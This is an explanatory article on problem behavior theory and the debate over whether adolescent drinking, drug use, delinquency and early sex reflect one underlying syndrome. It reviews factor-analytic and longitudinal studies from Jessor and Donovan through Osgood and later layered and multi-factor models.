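# Problem behavior theory and the dispute over a single adolescent problem-behavior syndrome

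## The view that one common factor underlies the behaviors

Problem behavior is behavior that conventional society regards as a problem or as undesirable, and that usually draws some response meant to control it, from a parent's disapproval to arrest. The American psychologist Richard Jessor and his co-author Shirley Jessor defined it in this way in 1977. Their account of its causes, problem behavior theory, traces it to a young person's personality, to the perceived environment (what they believe their parents and friends approve of and do), and to their other behavior. Researchers still dispute the claim that heavy drinking, drug use, rule-breaking and early sex go together because of one underlying tendency.

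Among the Colorado high-school students whom the Jessors had followed since 1969, when they were in junior high school, 61 percent of marijuana users had had sexual intercourse, compared with 18 percent of non-users. Jessor (2016) gives these figures in a volume of his collected papers, *The Origins and Development of Problem Behavior Theory*, as an example of how much such behaviors overlap. The Jessors found the same kind of overlap among drunkenness, marijuana use, delinquent acts and early intercourse, and in 1977 they suggested that the behaviors form a syndrome.

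John Donovan, a former student of Jessor's, and Jessor later took their definition of "syndrome" from a psychological dictionary: "a set of behaviors believed to have a common cause or basis". Calling the behaviors a syndrome in this sense means claiming both that they often occur together and that something unobserved produces the overlap. Jessor calls this common cause unconventionality, a weak attachment to conventional values. It shows in a young person's outlook (little religious feeling, little interest in doing well at school, tolerance of rule-breaking) and in the company they keep, such as friends who use drugs and approve of it.

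Supporters of this view must show both that a single variable underlies the correlations and that this variable is unconventionality. Their case for a single variable is statistical and held up in repeated tests, though on a narrow set of behaviors. Their case that the variable is unconventionality is less rigorous.

### The three studies of 1985

Until the mid-1980s most researchers had correlated the behaviors two at a time, which cannot show whether one cause or several lie behind a whole set. Donovan and Jessor (1985), in *Structure of problem behavior in adolescence and young adulthood*, tested the whole set at once. Their reasoning is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose that a single factor lies behind all the behaviors and that nothing else connects them. Each behavior then has a loading, the strength of its link to the factor, and the correlation between any two behaviors must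 equal the product of their loadings:

r(1,2) = λ₁ × λ₂

For the high-school men in 1972, the estimated loadings were .46 for times drunk in the past year, .60 for marijuana use, .41 for sexual experience and .89 for general deviant behavior. The model therefore implies a correlation of .46 × .89 = .41 between drunkenness and deviance, which matches the observed correlation. The largest discrepancy in this group was between drunkenness and sexual experience, where the model implies .19 and the observed correlation was .24.

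Four behaviors yield six correlations, which the model must reproduce with four loadings, so the data can fail to fit in two ways. To check the fit, one can split the behaviors into two pairs and multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. Under a single factor, the three possible splits must all give the same product, λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. For the 102 high-school men the products are .09, .10 and .13, which is close for a group of that size. Donovan and Jessor used a chi-square test to judge whether the overall discrepancy was larger than chance would explain, and they counted any p value above .05 as support for one factor. The p value for this group was .72, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because with about a hundred people the test can easily miss a real second factor.

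Study I applied the test to four groups from the Jessors' original project: 102 men and 142 women from the high-school sample, and 84 men and 100 women from a parallel sample of college students. Each group had two successive years of data, from 1971 to 1973, for eight analyses in all. The study measured problem drinking by frequency of drunkenness. The sexual measure covered intercourse at any time for the high-school students and in the past year for the college students. Deviance was a 26-item scale on which students reported how often they had done things such as shoplifting, vandalism, lying, skipping school, fighting and defying their parents.

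The one-factor model fit in seven of the eight analyses. The exception was the college men in 1972 (p = .05), for whom the three products were unequal, at .12, .06 and .01. In that group, sexual experience correlated .32 with deviance but only .04 with drunkenness, whereas a single factor would have put both correlations at nearly .19. Donovan and Jessor treated the failure as marginal, which is fair for one result in eight.

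The share of variance that the common factor explained in Study I deserves more attention than the failure. Squaring a loading gives the share of that behavior's variance that the factor accounts for. The average share ranged from 23 to 44 percent, and it was higher in high school than in college and higher for men than for women. Among the college men in 1973, sexual experience had a loading of .03, yet the model still passed the test (p = .51). A group can therefore pass even when one of the four behaviors is practically unrelated to the factor.

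The loadings also changed considerably between years. Among high-school men, the loading for drunkenness fell from .88 in 1971 to .46 in 1972, while the loading for deviance rose from .48 to .89. Loadings vary by chance in a sample of 102 people, but changes this large leave it open whether the factor was the same in both years.

Study II addressed the objection that the Colorado students were mostly white and middle-class. In 1978 the Research Triangle Institute had surveyed 4,918 students in grades 10 to 12 at 74 schools across the contiguous United States. Donovan and Jessor used the 1,208 boys and 1,444 girls in grades 11 and 12 who had complete data. They had five measures of behavior: cigarettes smoked per day, times drunk, marijuana use, the number of other illicit drugs ever used, and a 12-item deviance scale. The survey could not include questions about sex.

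They tested the model on four random 10 percent subsamples of each sex, with 105 to 156 students in each, rather than on the full groups. They reasoned that large samples lead researchers to reject good models over trivial discrepancies. Smaller samples also make a real second factor harder to detect. The model fit in all eight subsamples, with p values from .15 to .49, and the factor explained between 34 and 52 percent of the variance. Only one of the 40 loadings fell below .3, the one for cigarettes in one subsample of boys. In the full sample, the correlations ranged from .32 to .59 among the boys and from .36 to .65 among the girls, and were larger than most of those in Study I.

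In Study III, Donovan and Jessor studied the Colorado participants again as adults. By 1981 the high-school group was 25 to 27 years old and the college group about 30. Sexual experience no longer made sense as a problem behavior at that age, so they measured drunkenness, marijuana use, the number of other illicit drugs used in the past six months, and deviance, using a shorter scale suited to adults. A one-factor model fit the data in all eight analyses, four from 1979 and four from 1981, though only narrowly for the high-school women in 1979 (p = .053). Illicit drugs other than marijuana had the highest loading in seven of the eight. Two loadings were indistinguishable from zero, both in 1979, for drunkenness among the high-school women (.10) and deviance among the college men (.07).

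The one-factor model thus passed in 23 of 24 analyses, an impressive record across both sexes, three kinds of sample and about a decade. But the choice of measures made a single factor easier to find. Four of the five behaviors in Study II and three of the four in Study III are forms of substance use, so the common factor may largely reflect drug-taking. Deviance also entered every analysis as one summed score. Donovan and Jessor had sound reasons for this, because a 26-item total is more reliable than its items and most single acts are rare. But an analysis that uses only the total cannot show whether stealing, fighting and truancy vary separately.

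### Later samples and the behaviors they covered

Donovan, Jessor and Costa (1988), in *Syndrome of problem behavior in adolescence*, examined whether the result held in the mid-1980s, after marijuana had become more acceptable, drunk driving had become less acceptable, and attitudes to sex had loosened. They repeated the high-school analysis on 162 male and 226 female students in grades 11 and 12 whom they had tested in northeastern Colorado in 1985. The four behaviors were those of Study I, with intercourse measured as yes or no. One factor again fit the data (p = .50 for the young men and .28 for the young women). Here the loadings had the same order in both sexes: drunkenness (.85 for men, .74 for women), marijuana (.67, .62), deviance (.63, .59) and intercourse (.57, .48). The factor explained 47 percent of the variance among the men and 37 percent among the women, against 39 and 28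 percent in 1972. The model still fit when they replaced the yes-or-no measure with how often students had had intercourse in the past year.

Of the samples, this one supports the one-factor view most clearly. The factor loadings are high and orderly, every pair of behaviors correlates, and sexual behavior belongs to the cluster in both sexes.

Researchers outside Colorado reached the same conclusion. Vingilis and Adlaf (1990), in *The structure of problem behaviour among Ontario high school students*, analyzed a province-wide school survey using confirmatory factor analysis, which tests data against a structure specified in advance. They found that drinking, problem drinking, drug use, risky driving and delinquency correlated strongly and systematically enough to imply a syndrome. Including risky driving is useful because it is neither drug use nor a typical adolescent crime. Drinking and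 problem drinking are so similar that they would correlate under almost any theory.

The largest of these samples is Irish. O'Connor, Dolphin and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling problem behaviors in a nationally representative sample of adolescents*, analyzed the answers of 6,062 young people aged 12 to 19 and found that behaviors such as alcohol and drug use loaded significantly on a single factor for both sexes. Social background, the perceived environment and personality together explained more than 40 percent of the variance in problem behavior, close to what Jessor's group had found in Colorado. Fitzgerald, Maguire and Dooley (2016), in *Substance misuse and behavioral adjustment problems in Irish adolescents*, used the same survey and counted alcohol behavior, poor behavioral adjustment and problematic substance use as problem behavior.

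The samples differ a good deal in which behaviors they put to the test:

| Analysis | Sample | Behaviors | Sexual behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donovan and Jessor, Study I | Colorado high-school and college students, 1971–1973 | Drunkenness, marijuana, intercourse, deviance scale | Yes |
| Donovan and Jessor, Study II | US students in grades 11–12, 1978 | Cigarettes, drunkenness, marijuana, other illicit drugs, deviance scale | No |
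| Donovan and Jessor, Study III | Colorado participants as adults, 1979 and 1981 | Drunkenness, marijuana, other illicit drugs, deviance scale | No |
| Donovan and colleagues | Colorado students in grades 11–12, 1985 | Drunkenness, marijuana, intercourse, deviance scale | Yes |
| Vingilis and Adlaf | Ontario high-school students | Drinking, problem drinking, drug use, risky driving, delinquency | No |
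| O'Connor and colleagues | Irish adolescents aged 12–19 | Alcohol and drug use, among others | Not named |

Early sex was one of the four behaviors that first suggested a syndrome to the Jessors, but the evidence that it belongs in the syndrome comes only from Colorado students. That evidence was absent among college men in 1973 but solid in 1985. The evidence that drinking, drug use and delinquency share a factor is much broader.

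### Why Donovan and Jessor call the factor unconventionality

Factor analysis shows how strongly each behavior loads on a common factor, but not what that factor is. Donovan and Jessor acknowledged that correlational data can only suggest what the common cause is. They hypothesized that it was unconventionality and offered three kinds of support.

The oldest evidence for a common factor is that the separate behaviors have largely the same correlates. Adolescents who use marijuana, have drinking problems, commit delinquent acts or have intercourse early tend to value academic achievement less and independence more, to be less religious, to tolerate deviance more, to look more to their friends and less to their parents, and to have friends who approve of such behavior and engage in it themselves. This overlap is probably the best single reason to take the common-factor view seriously, because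 one would expect the correlates to differ if each behavior had its own cause.

Another comes from behavior that society approves of. If the factor is unconventionality, churchgoing and good grades ought to have negative loadings. School matters entered the 1985 analyses in two places, on opposite sides. Truancy was an item in the 26-item deviance scale and so counted as problem behavior. Grades counted as conventional behavior, next to church attendance. (Students reported their own grades, and these correlated at .8 with the school records.)

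The results tend to go in the predicted direction, but they are often weak. Among the high-school men of 1972, grades correlated with the four problem behaviors at −.27 to −.37, but in the data from the year before the same correlations were only −.02 to −.13. In Study I, grades had no significant loading in any sample, and church attendance had one only in the college sample. In the 1978 national data, both had negative loadings in every subsample. With them added, however, a single factor no longer fit three of the four male subsamples or one of the four female ones, and Donovan and Jessor conceded that for men conventional behavior may be a second, correlated factor. Churchgoing and good grades also correlated at only .12 among the boys and .17 among the girls in that survey, although two good indicators of one conventional outlook ought to correlate more strongly. The 1985 student data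 gave clearer support, with grades correlating negatively with all four problem behaviors in both sexes, at −.24 to −.39.

The third piece of evidence looks the most decisive. Donovan and Jessor built an index of conventionality from the theory's personality and social measures: religiosity, intolerance of deviance, conservative social and political attitudes, stricter control by friends, and having friends who are religious, model less drug use, and approve of it less. They included this index in the factor analyses along with the problem behaviors. It loaded strongly in all 12 analyses, in the opposite direction from the behaviors, and in 10 of them a single factor still accounted for all the correlations.

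Some of that success follows from what went into the index. On any theory of adolescence, young people whose friends smoke marijuana are more likely to smoke it, and intolerance of deviance is an attitude toward the very acts on the deviance scale. Jessor's group recognized the difference between close and distant predictors, and in *Problem behavior and young adulthood*, Jessor, Donovan and Costa (1991) attributed the strong showing of the friends measures to their closeness to the behavior. The 12 of 12 result shows that the factor goes with attitudes and friendships favorable to the behaviors, but it is weaker evidence that a broad outlook on life, with religion and schoolwork as equal parts, drives all the behaviors.

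### Levels that fall with age, correlations that stay

Most of the Colorado participants who had been problem drinkers in adolescence had stopped being problem drinkers by their twenties. By 1981 general deviance had declined, as had the shares of problem drinkers and heavier marijuana users, but the behaviors were still correlated. Jessor and colleagues added cigarette smoking to the adult measures and found that a single higher-order factor could still account for the correlations among five problem behaviors.

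Donovan and Jessor inferred from the two trends together that young adults may tend to give up several problem behaviors at the same time rather than one after another. A common cause would produce this pattern, because the behaviors that depend on it would all weaken as it weakened. The follow-up also provided evidence that the factor analyses could not. Participants whose problem behavior had decreased since adolescence had become more conventional, those whose problem behavior had increased had become less conventional, and those whose problem behavior had not changed were as conventional as before. The shift toward conventionality was largest among those who had initially been least conventional.

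This holds for groups, but it does not show whether opinions or behavior changed first. A person who marries, takes a steady job and stops getting drunk may well come to hold more conventional opinions as a result. Jessor and colleagues acknowledged that they could not directly examine how much adult roles were responsible. They also had no measurements between the early 1970s and 1979, so their data cannot show whether individual participants gave up drinking and drugs in the same year or several years apart.

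### What its holders concede

Donovan and Jessor acknowledged that their evidence rested entirely on self-report. Earlier comparisons with police records, reports from peers and polygraph examinations had broadly supported the honesty of such answers. But when one person fills in every scale in one sitting, a habit of answering boastfully, cautiously or carelessly can raise all the correlations together, and in a factor analysis this looks just like a common cause. The 1988 team also noted that young people who take part in surveys are more conventional than those who don't, which leaves out some of the extreme cases and lowers the correlations. They did not think anyone could say which bias was larger.

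The Colorado samples were also unrepresentative. Only 53 percent of the junior-high students and about 60 percent of the college students whom the Jessors first approached took part, and few participants were extremely involved in any problem behavior. Study II partly addresses this objection because it used a national sample, but it left out sexual behavior.

Donovan and Jessor conceded that the behaviors might go together because young people see them as interchangeable ways of reaching the same goal, because they learn and keep performing them together, or because certain settings provide them all at once. Their example of a setting is an unchaperoned party, where alcohol, cigarettes, marijuana and sex are all available and friends encourage each of them. Any of these explanations could produce correlations that one factor fits, and none requires a common trait within the person.

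It is hard to say whether this counts against the theory, because Jessor locates unconventionality in a person's social surroundings as well as in the person. Having friends who hold such parties is therefore part of it. That breadth makes the theory more realistic than a pure trait account, but also harder to refute. In a 1991 essay, Jessor attributed the pattern partly to how adolescent life is organized and partly to functions the behaviors share. For example, drug use and early sex can both be ways of showing independence from one's parents.

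### What the view predicts

If one factor produces the correlations, several things should follow that go beyond a good fit in a given sample.

If a single factor underlies the behaviors, one behavior should not predict another among people with the same level of the factor. For example, if the factor is unconventionality, two equally unconventional students should be equally likely to steal, even if only one smokes marijuana. Any remaining association between two particular behaviors, such as using marijuana and using other illicit drugs, would count against the strict form of the view.

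A risk factor that works through the common factor should correlate with each behavior in proportion to that behavior's loading. The adult data allow a rough check. Jessor and colleagues found that the theory's variables explained marijuana use about as well as they explained overall involvement, general deviance less well, and cigarette smoking least well. For the college participants, the results for smoking were not significant. These results fit the strict view if smoking has a low loading. In the 1978 survey, its loading was low among boys, between .24 and .53, but reached .65 in one group of girls. A risk factor that strongly affected one high-loading behavior but had no effect on another such behavior would be a more serious problem for the strict view.

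A third prediction is that the amount of trouble a young person gets into should predict later trouble better than the kind does. Jessor and colleagues cite a 1980 review by Lee Robins, who concluded from longitudinal research that earlier deviant behavior best predicts later deviant behavior and that the specific nature of the earlier acts is relatively unimportant. This fits the syndrome view, which treats each act as a sign of the person's position on the same underlying factor.

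The view's most important practical prediction is that a prevention program that made young people less unconventional would reduce drinking, drug use, delinquency and early sex together, while a program that targeted only one of them would leave their common cause in place. Jessor mocked the usual practice as a "problem-of-the-week" approach, with teenage pregnancy this week and drunk driving the next, and a separate federal agency for each. Trials of prevention programs can test this prediction in a way that surveys cannot.

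By 1991, Jessor had reported that the evidence for a common pattern was strongest for problem behaviors and weaker for risky health habits such as poor diet and lack of exercise, which were only modestly related to one another. This fits reasonably well with unconventionality as the common factor, since few adults treat a teenager's poor eating habits as defiance.

Even in the 1985 data, which favor the view, the common factor left unexplained more than half of the variance in the behaviors among young men and more than 60 percent among young women. Donovan and colleagues attributed the rest to measurement error and to differences among the behaviors in what they mean to young people and how much peers support them. Accepting those differences means granting that each behavior has causes of its own, because they are not error. If the unexplained variance were only measurement error, the syndrome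 would account for nearly all the reliable variance.

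## The view that each behavior is part general tendency, part its own

The surveys behind the one-factor view could not separate real variance from measurement error in what the common factor left unexplained. Osgood, Johnston and colleagues did this in *The Generality of Deviance in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (1988), using answers the same people gave on three occasions. A general tendency toward deviance accounted for almost all of the overlap between behaviors. But each behavior also had lasting influences of its own, and these mattered about as much as the general tendency.

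The data came from Monitoring the Future, a national survey of American high-school seniors that follows some members of each class after graduation. Osgood and his co-authors analyzed 975 respondents, all of them white, who had answered three times between about age 18 and age 22. The survey deliberately follows a larger share of drug users than of other students, so the analysis gave drug users less weight, for a weighted sample of 717. At each wave the respondents reported on heavy drinking, marijuana use, use of other illegal drugs, dangerous driving, and other crimes, but not on sexual behavior.

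### What repeated measurement adds

When a survey is given once and yields one score per behavior, factor analysis divides each behavior's variance into a part shared with the other behaviors and a remainder. Some of the remainder is specific variance. For example, a student may drink because his older brother buys the beer, which need not make him steal. The rest is error, as when a student misremembers the past year or ticks the wrong box. Analysts cannot separate the two using that survey alone, because neither correlates with anything else in the data.

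They come apart when the same people answer again. The student with the obliging brother will probably drink a lot next year too, but he is unlikely to tick the wrong box in the same direction twice. A person's score on behavior j at wave t therefore has three parts:

score(j, t) = λⱼ × G(t) + Sⱼ(t) + error

Here G is the general tendency, λⱼ is behavior j's loading on G, and Sⱼ is the part specific to that behavior. Unlike error, both G and Sⱼ can persist from one wave to the next.

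Suppose, for example, that drinking and theft each load .6 on the general tendency, and that the general tendency correlates .8 from one wave to the next. Suppose also that drinking correlates .60 with itself one wave later and .47 two waves later.

| Correlation between | Due to the general tendency | Due to the specific part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking and theft, same wave | .36 | 0 | .36 |
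| Drinking and theft, one wave apart | .29 | 0 | .29 |
| Drinking and drinking, one wave apart | .29 | .31 | .60 |
| Drinking and drinking, two waves apart | .23 | .24 | .47 |

The general tendency contributes .6 × .6 × .8 = .29 to any correlation across one interval, whether between drinking and later theft or between drinking and later drinking. Since drinking correlates .60 with later drinking, the other .31 must come from something lasting that is specific to drinking.

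A third wave is needed because the .31 could come from a large specific part that changes quickly or a smaller one that hardly changes. If the specific part fades at a steady rate, the drop from .31 over one interval to .24 over two gives its full size at any one wave, which is .31 × .31 / .24 = .40. The variance in drinking is then 36 percent general, 40 percent specific and 24 percent error. The general tendency explains 47 percent of the reliable variance (.36 / .76) but all of the correlation between drinking and theft.

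This method treats variance as reliable only if it lasts. A month of heavy drinking after a breakup is real, but it would count as error because it no longer shows up two years later. Repeated questioning removes the effect of careless answers but not of consistent dishonesty. Someone who always understates his drinking adds to the variance specific to drinking, and someone who always understates everything adds to the variance attributed to the general tendency.

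### From one stable factor to six

Five behaviors measured at three waves yield 105 correlations. Thirty of these link different behaviors at the same wave, 60 link different behaviors at different waves, and 15 link a behavior with itself at another wave. Osgood and colleagues added to their model in steps, so readers can see which correlations each addition was meant to explain.

They began with the correlations within each wave, the kind that Donovan and Jessor had analyzed. One general factor accounted for 93 percent of this association. The remaining misfit was statistically significant, so a strict test rejects the one-factor model, but this rejection deserves little weight because the chi-square value depends on sample size. Discrepancies of the same size among the 102 Colorado high-school men would have given a value about one-seventh as large, and the model would have had a much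 better chance of passing. The two teams' results are close on how the behaviors are related at a given age.

In the next model, only the general factor persisted from wave to wave, as one would expect if each behavior were simply an expression of unconventionality. This model explained only about half of the association over time, and its fit index was .715, where 1 means the model reproduces the data completely. It fell short because people's general deviance at 18 was not enough to account for how consistently they continued the same particular behaviors.

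Osgood and colleagues then gave each behavior its own stable factor, for a total of six with the general one. The fit index rose to .982, closing about 94 percent of the gap the previous model had left. Extra factors always improve the fit somewhat, but rarely by that much.

In this model, the general tendency accounted for 27 to 74 percent of the reliable variance, depending on the behavior, and for more than half only in crime. For drinking, marijuana use, other drug use and dangerous driving, most of the lasting differences between people were specific to the behavior. Osgood and colleagues concluded that theories of a single general tendency can explain "some, but far from all, of the meaningful variance".

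Donovan, Jessor and Costa attributed the unexplained variance in their 1985 Colorado data to measurement error and to differences among the behaviors. These shares show that both are present, and that the differences are too large to treat as a detail. Lee Robins's conclusion that earlier deviance predicts later deviance, whatever its kind, also needs qualifying. It should hold best for crime, where the general share is largest. For the other four behaviors, a prediction of what an 18-year-old will be doing at 22 should be based on both what he is doing now and how much trouble he is in overall.

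A model with a general factor and a specific factor for every behavior will fit almost any data, but its estimates are still informative. Specific shares close to zero would have supported a single syndrome, while general shares close to zero would have left nothing for a syndrome to explain. The estimates for these five behaviors fell well away from both extremes, a result the model did not guarantee.

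National trends are further evidence of specific influences. *Changes in Deviant Behavior during Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, a summary of results from Monitoring the Future, reports that different deviant behaviors followed different trends over the years, and it also concludes that a full explanation needs both general and specific factors. If changes in young people's general conventionality caused every trend, the behaviors would rise and fall together. But these trends are changes in averages. Marijuana could become scarcer for everyone without changing which students smoke more of it than others, so the trends support the idea of specific causes without showing that those causes account for half of the lasting differences between people.

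### One effect out of twenty

Behaviors can also correlate because one leads to another. Drinking might lead to crime, or marijuana to other drugs. Osgood and colleagues pointed out that if deviance were wholly general, no type could influence any other.

Each of the five behaviors could affect the other four, giving twenty possible effects. Once the model included the general and specific factors, the only significant effect was that marijuana use raised later use of other illicit drugs.

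The exception is hard to interpret. Twenty tests at the usual 5 percent level would produce one significant result by chance on average, and if the tests were independent, there would be a 64 percent chance of at least one. But drug researchers had proposed this sequence well before 1988, so it was not just a random pair. Even a real association need not mean that marijuana itself leads people to other drugs. A dealer who sells both, or a group of friends who use both, would produce the same pattern, and the model had no general drug-use factor to account for it.

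The nineteen other results weaken the idea that the behaviors correlate because one sets off another over the years, but they cannot rule out faster effects. If getting drunk leads someone to drive home recklessly the same night, that effect would appear in these data as a correlation within a wave, which the model attributes to the general tendency.

### The same test among detained teenagers

A sample of white high-school seniors is a narrow basis for conclusions about deviance, and it excludes dropouts, among whom serious delinquency is more common. Dembo, Williams and colleagues (1992), in *Generality of Deviance*, fitted the same kind of model to 201 juvenile detainees whom they followed over time. They combined questions about 23 delinquent acts into five scales covering theft, drug sales, crimes against persons, the more serious "index" offenses, and general delinquency. Such studies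 usually rely on self-report alone, but these detainees also gave urine samples.

A general factor alone did not fit the data, so the model also included specific factors for alcohol and delinquency. Each behavior except alcohol use partly reflected the general tendency and was partly distinct. The results were similar for boys and girls and did not depend on race, which eases some of the concern about the all-white sample of 1988. The exception for alcohol counts somewhat against the syndrome, because heavy drinking was one of the behaviors Jessor's group began with, and drunkenness had the highest loading of all among the Colorado students of 1985. Perhaps drinking is so common among detained teenagers that it no longer distinguishes the more deviant from the less deviant.

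The detainees' own reports of drug use loaded highly on the general factor, whereas their urine test results were the strongest indicators of the specific drug factor. If a general tendency toward deviance drives drug use, both measures should reflect it. One explanation is that the general factor partly measures how people answer questionnaires, since a boy who admits to drug use on a form may also be readier to admit to theft. Another is that a urine test detects only fairly recent use of certain drugs, so it is a poor measure of a person's habits over a year. Dembo and colleagues recommended using both kinds of measure. Their result doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is a reason to think that the general factor's shares in questionnaire studies, including the 27 to 74 percent of 1988, may be too high.

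### Layered models

Most later researchers reached the same kind of answer by a different method. They measured each kind of behavior with several questions, rather than following one score per behavior over several years, and used a model with three layers. Single acts are at the bottom, narrower factors such as drug use or aggression are above them, and a second-order factor at the top explains why the narrower factors correlate.

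The general factor's influence on a single act is the product of two loadings. If "hit someone" has a loading of .8 on aggression, and aggression has a loading of .7 on the general factor, the general factor accounts for (.8 × .7)², or 31 percent, of the variance in hitting. Aggression accounts for another 33 percent independently of the general factor, and the remaining 36 percent is particular to the question or is error. In such a model "specific" refers to a family of acts, whereas Osgood and colleagues used it to refer to one behavior that persists.

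McGee and Newcomb (1992), in *General deviance syndrome*, tested a layered model at four ages from early adolescence to adulthood and found support for a general factor above the narrower ones. The repeated tests matter because a general factor that appeared only in the high-school years might mostly reflect schools and parents forbidding all these behaviors at once.

The most detailed layered model comes from Montreal. Le Blanc and Bouthillier (2003), in *A developmental test of the general deviance syndrome*, studied 506 boys and 150 girls aged 12 to 18 whom courts had dealt with under Canada's Young Offenders Act. Their model had four levels. They sorted 45 deviant behaviors into nine types, such as theft, vandalism, substance use and rebellion at school, and grouped these into four broader forms: violence against people, covert property crime, conflict with authority, and dangerous driving.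 General deviance was the top level.

The data supported the general construct, and its structure was the same for girls and boys. The test was demanding because all of the participants had been in trouble with the law. A sample without well-behaved teenagers varies less in general deviance, which tends to weaken the correlations that a general factor must explain. Le Blanc and Bouthillier also used the age at which each kind of behavior began as a sign of development, while most studies record only whether or how often people did something. They wrote that nobody had yet tested the general and specific views together, particularly with longitudinal data. That may be right for 45 behaviors, but Osgood and colleagues had tested both views together fifteen years earlier, with three waves of data.

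In a layered model, a possible cause can act on the general factor, on a narrower one, or on both. White, Farrell and colleagues (2000), in *The Structure of Self-reported Aggression, Drug Use, and Delinquent Behaviors*, gave questionnaires to 988 urban and 1,895 rural middle-school students. They found factors for aggression, drug use and delinquency under one higher-order factor. The structure was much the same for urban and rural students and for boys and girls. Physical and nonphysical aggression did not form separate factors.

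They then related the factors to influences such as peer pressure to use drugs and attitudes favorable to aggression. These influences were associated with the second-order factor and also with the relevant narrower factor. Under a strict one-factor view, peer pressure to use drugs should relate to drug use, aggression and delinquency only in proportion to their loadings, so its additional association with drug use is evidence against that view. Its association with the second-order factor is equally important evidence against the view that the behaviors are separate, because it means that pressure to use drugs also goes with aggression and delinquency. The students answered only once, so the study cannot show whether the pressure came before the behavior. Good fit alone also cannot favor this layered model over one with three correlated factors, because the two models fit equally well when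 there are three narrower factors.

### Change over sixteen years

If the general and specific parts are separate, they should be able to change at different rates and for different reasons. Ullman and Newcomb (1999), in *Transition From Adolescent to Adult*, examined this in a study that had begun with seventh-, eighth- and ninth-graders at 11 Los Angeles-area schools. They had complete data at five points over 16 years for 350 people. They used latent growth curve modeling to estimate each person's starting level and rate of change, and then to test what predicted each.

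General deviance, illicit drug use, crime and lack of social conformity all declined as the participants grew up, but use of legal drugs did not. These declines agree with what Jessor's group saw in Colorado, and the exception need not be a serious problem for their theory. Jessor's definition covers behavior that society disapproves of, and few people object to a thirty-year-old who drinks. Still, someone who kept drinking while giving up the other behaviors must have had a reason to drink that was separate from the general tendency.

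The predictors also differed. Family and attitudes mainly predicted the level and rate of change of general deviance and of social conformity, while peer influence mainly predicted those of illicit drug use and crime. Jessor's account puts friends and personal values together under unconventionality, and the index of conventionality that Donovan and Jessor added to their factor analyses included both. The Los Angeles results suggest that family and values shape how far people depart from convention in general, while friends shape the form this takes. But these results come from 350 people who answered all five surveys over 16 years, and such people are likely to be more settled than those who drop out.

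### Why both camps can cite these studies

*The Three Latent Classes of Adolescent Delinquency*, a 2011 article on Australian teenagers by Hasking, Scheier and ben Abdallah, reviews the evidence for one factor and for several in its introduction. It lists McGee and Newcomb among the researchers who found one factor sufficient, and White and colleagues among those who needed separate factors for substance use and delinquency. A footnote connects Osgood and colleagues with the idea of deviance as a unified phenomenon. But all three teams reported a general factor together with narrower ones.

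The classification is understandable because a model of this kind supports two different claims. Osgood and colleagues found that the general tendency accounted for virtually all of the correlation between behaviors, but for less than half of the variation in four of the five behaviors themselves. Someone who wants to know why drug users also steal will therefore cite the 1988 article for the syndrome, while someone who wants to know why a particular person uses drugs will cite it against the syndrome. The sentence "one factor accounts for problem behavior" is true of the correlations and false of the behaviors, and authors on both sides often don't say which they mean.

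The studies' conclusions also depend on their purposes. McGee and Newcomb were testing how far the general deviance syndrome named in their title extended. White and colleagues were evaluating a questionnaire. They found a similar structure and advised researchers to score aggression, drug use and delinquency separately, advice that can be right even if there is a general syndrome.

Researchers still disagree about how much the general tendency explains compared with the specific ones. Javakhishvili, Vazsonyi and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 9,498 young people in the Republic of Georgia about deviance, risk-taking and alcohol. They fitted a second-order model and a bifactor model, in which every question depends directly on the general factor and on one specific factor. Both fitted well, and the general factor explained far more of the variance than the specific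 factors did. Although the researchers had expected this result, it is real evidence for a single syndrome, and their sample was nearly ten times as large as that of Osgood and colleagues.

Part of the difference may come from the method. In a single survey, anything that affects all of a person's answers that day, such as mood, haste or a wish to shock, adds to the general factor. Over three waves, only influences that last do. The general share also depends on which behaviors the researchers include. Outside the study of delinquency, Pocuca, Geoffroy and colleagues (2023) compared models of mental health symptoms, including substance use, in 1,515 adolescents at ages 15 and 17. They preferred the same structure, a bifactor model, to a single factor, correlated factors and a higher-order model.

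### What follows for prevention

Jessor expected a program that reduced unconventionality to reduce all the problem behaviors. On the intermediate view it would still do so, but by different amounts, which can be roughly estimated from the 1988 results. The general tendency's effect on a behavior is proportional to the square root of the share of the behavior's variance that it explains. A program that lowered the general tendency by one standard deviation would lower crime by about .86 of a standard deviation, counting only reliable variance, and the behavior that the tendency influences least by about .52, which is still a large benefit.

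On this view, a program against one behavior, such as a campaign that made alcohol harder to buy, would act mostly on the part specific to that behavior. It could reduce drinking without affecting theft or dangerous driving, and this would not show that it had missed the real cause. Jessor's "problem-of-the-week" criticism is therefore weaker for drinking and drug use, where most of the lasting variance is specific to each behavior, than for crime.

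## The view that there are several separate kinds of problem behavior

Osgood and colleagues kept a general tendency in their model because it accounted for nearly all of the overlap between behaviors. Other researchers doubt that it belongs there. They think drug use has one set of causes, stealing and fighting have another, and early sex may have a third. In this view, the behaviors correlate because some causes belong to more than one set, but no single cause underlies all of them. The corresponding statistical model is a correlated-factors model, which has several factors that may correlate and no general factor above them.

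The best argument for this view is that correlations among problem behaviors don't show that the behaviors share a single cause. Suppose some drug users steal to pay for drugs, drunk teenagers get into fights, and teenagers who steal together also drink together. A general factor might then describe the correlations fairly well, but it would only summarize several separate processes, so a prevention program aimed at the factor would have nothing to act on.

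Some supporters of this view test how many factors are needed to explain the correlations among problem behaviors. Others group teenagers by their behavior and look for those who often engage in one kind of problem behavior but rarely in another.

### Several factors instead of one

Gillmore and colleagues (1991), in *Structure of problem behaviors in preadolescence*, found that they needed several factors to describe preadolescents' problem behavior. Few children of that age go to the unchaperoned parties that Donovan and Jessor described. If such settings help to create the syndrome, the behaviors should be less strongly correlated in childhood than in high school, and this result fits that expectation. Another possible explanation is that few children have tried drugs, so any correlation with drug use depends on a handful of them.

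Studies that find several factors usually find that the factors correlate. Reitz, Deković and Meijer (2005) point out in *The Structure and Stability of Externalizing and Internalizing Problem Behavior* that this leaves room for a higher-level general factor. The size of the correlation matters, because two factors that correlate at .9 share 81 percent of their variance and are one thing for most purposes, while two that correlate at .3 share only 9 percent.

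Basen-Engquist, Edmundson and Parcel, in *Structure of health risk behavior among high school students*, tested Jessor's claim on a statewide survey of 5,537 students. They used multidimensional scaling, which maps the behaviors, placing those that go together close to each other. If the behaviors varied along one dimension, they should fall on a line. Every indicator pointed to more than one dimension, and a version of the method that allows the weights of the dimensions to differ between groups of students produced four.

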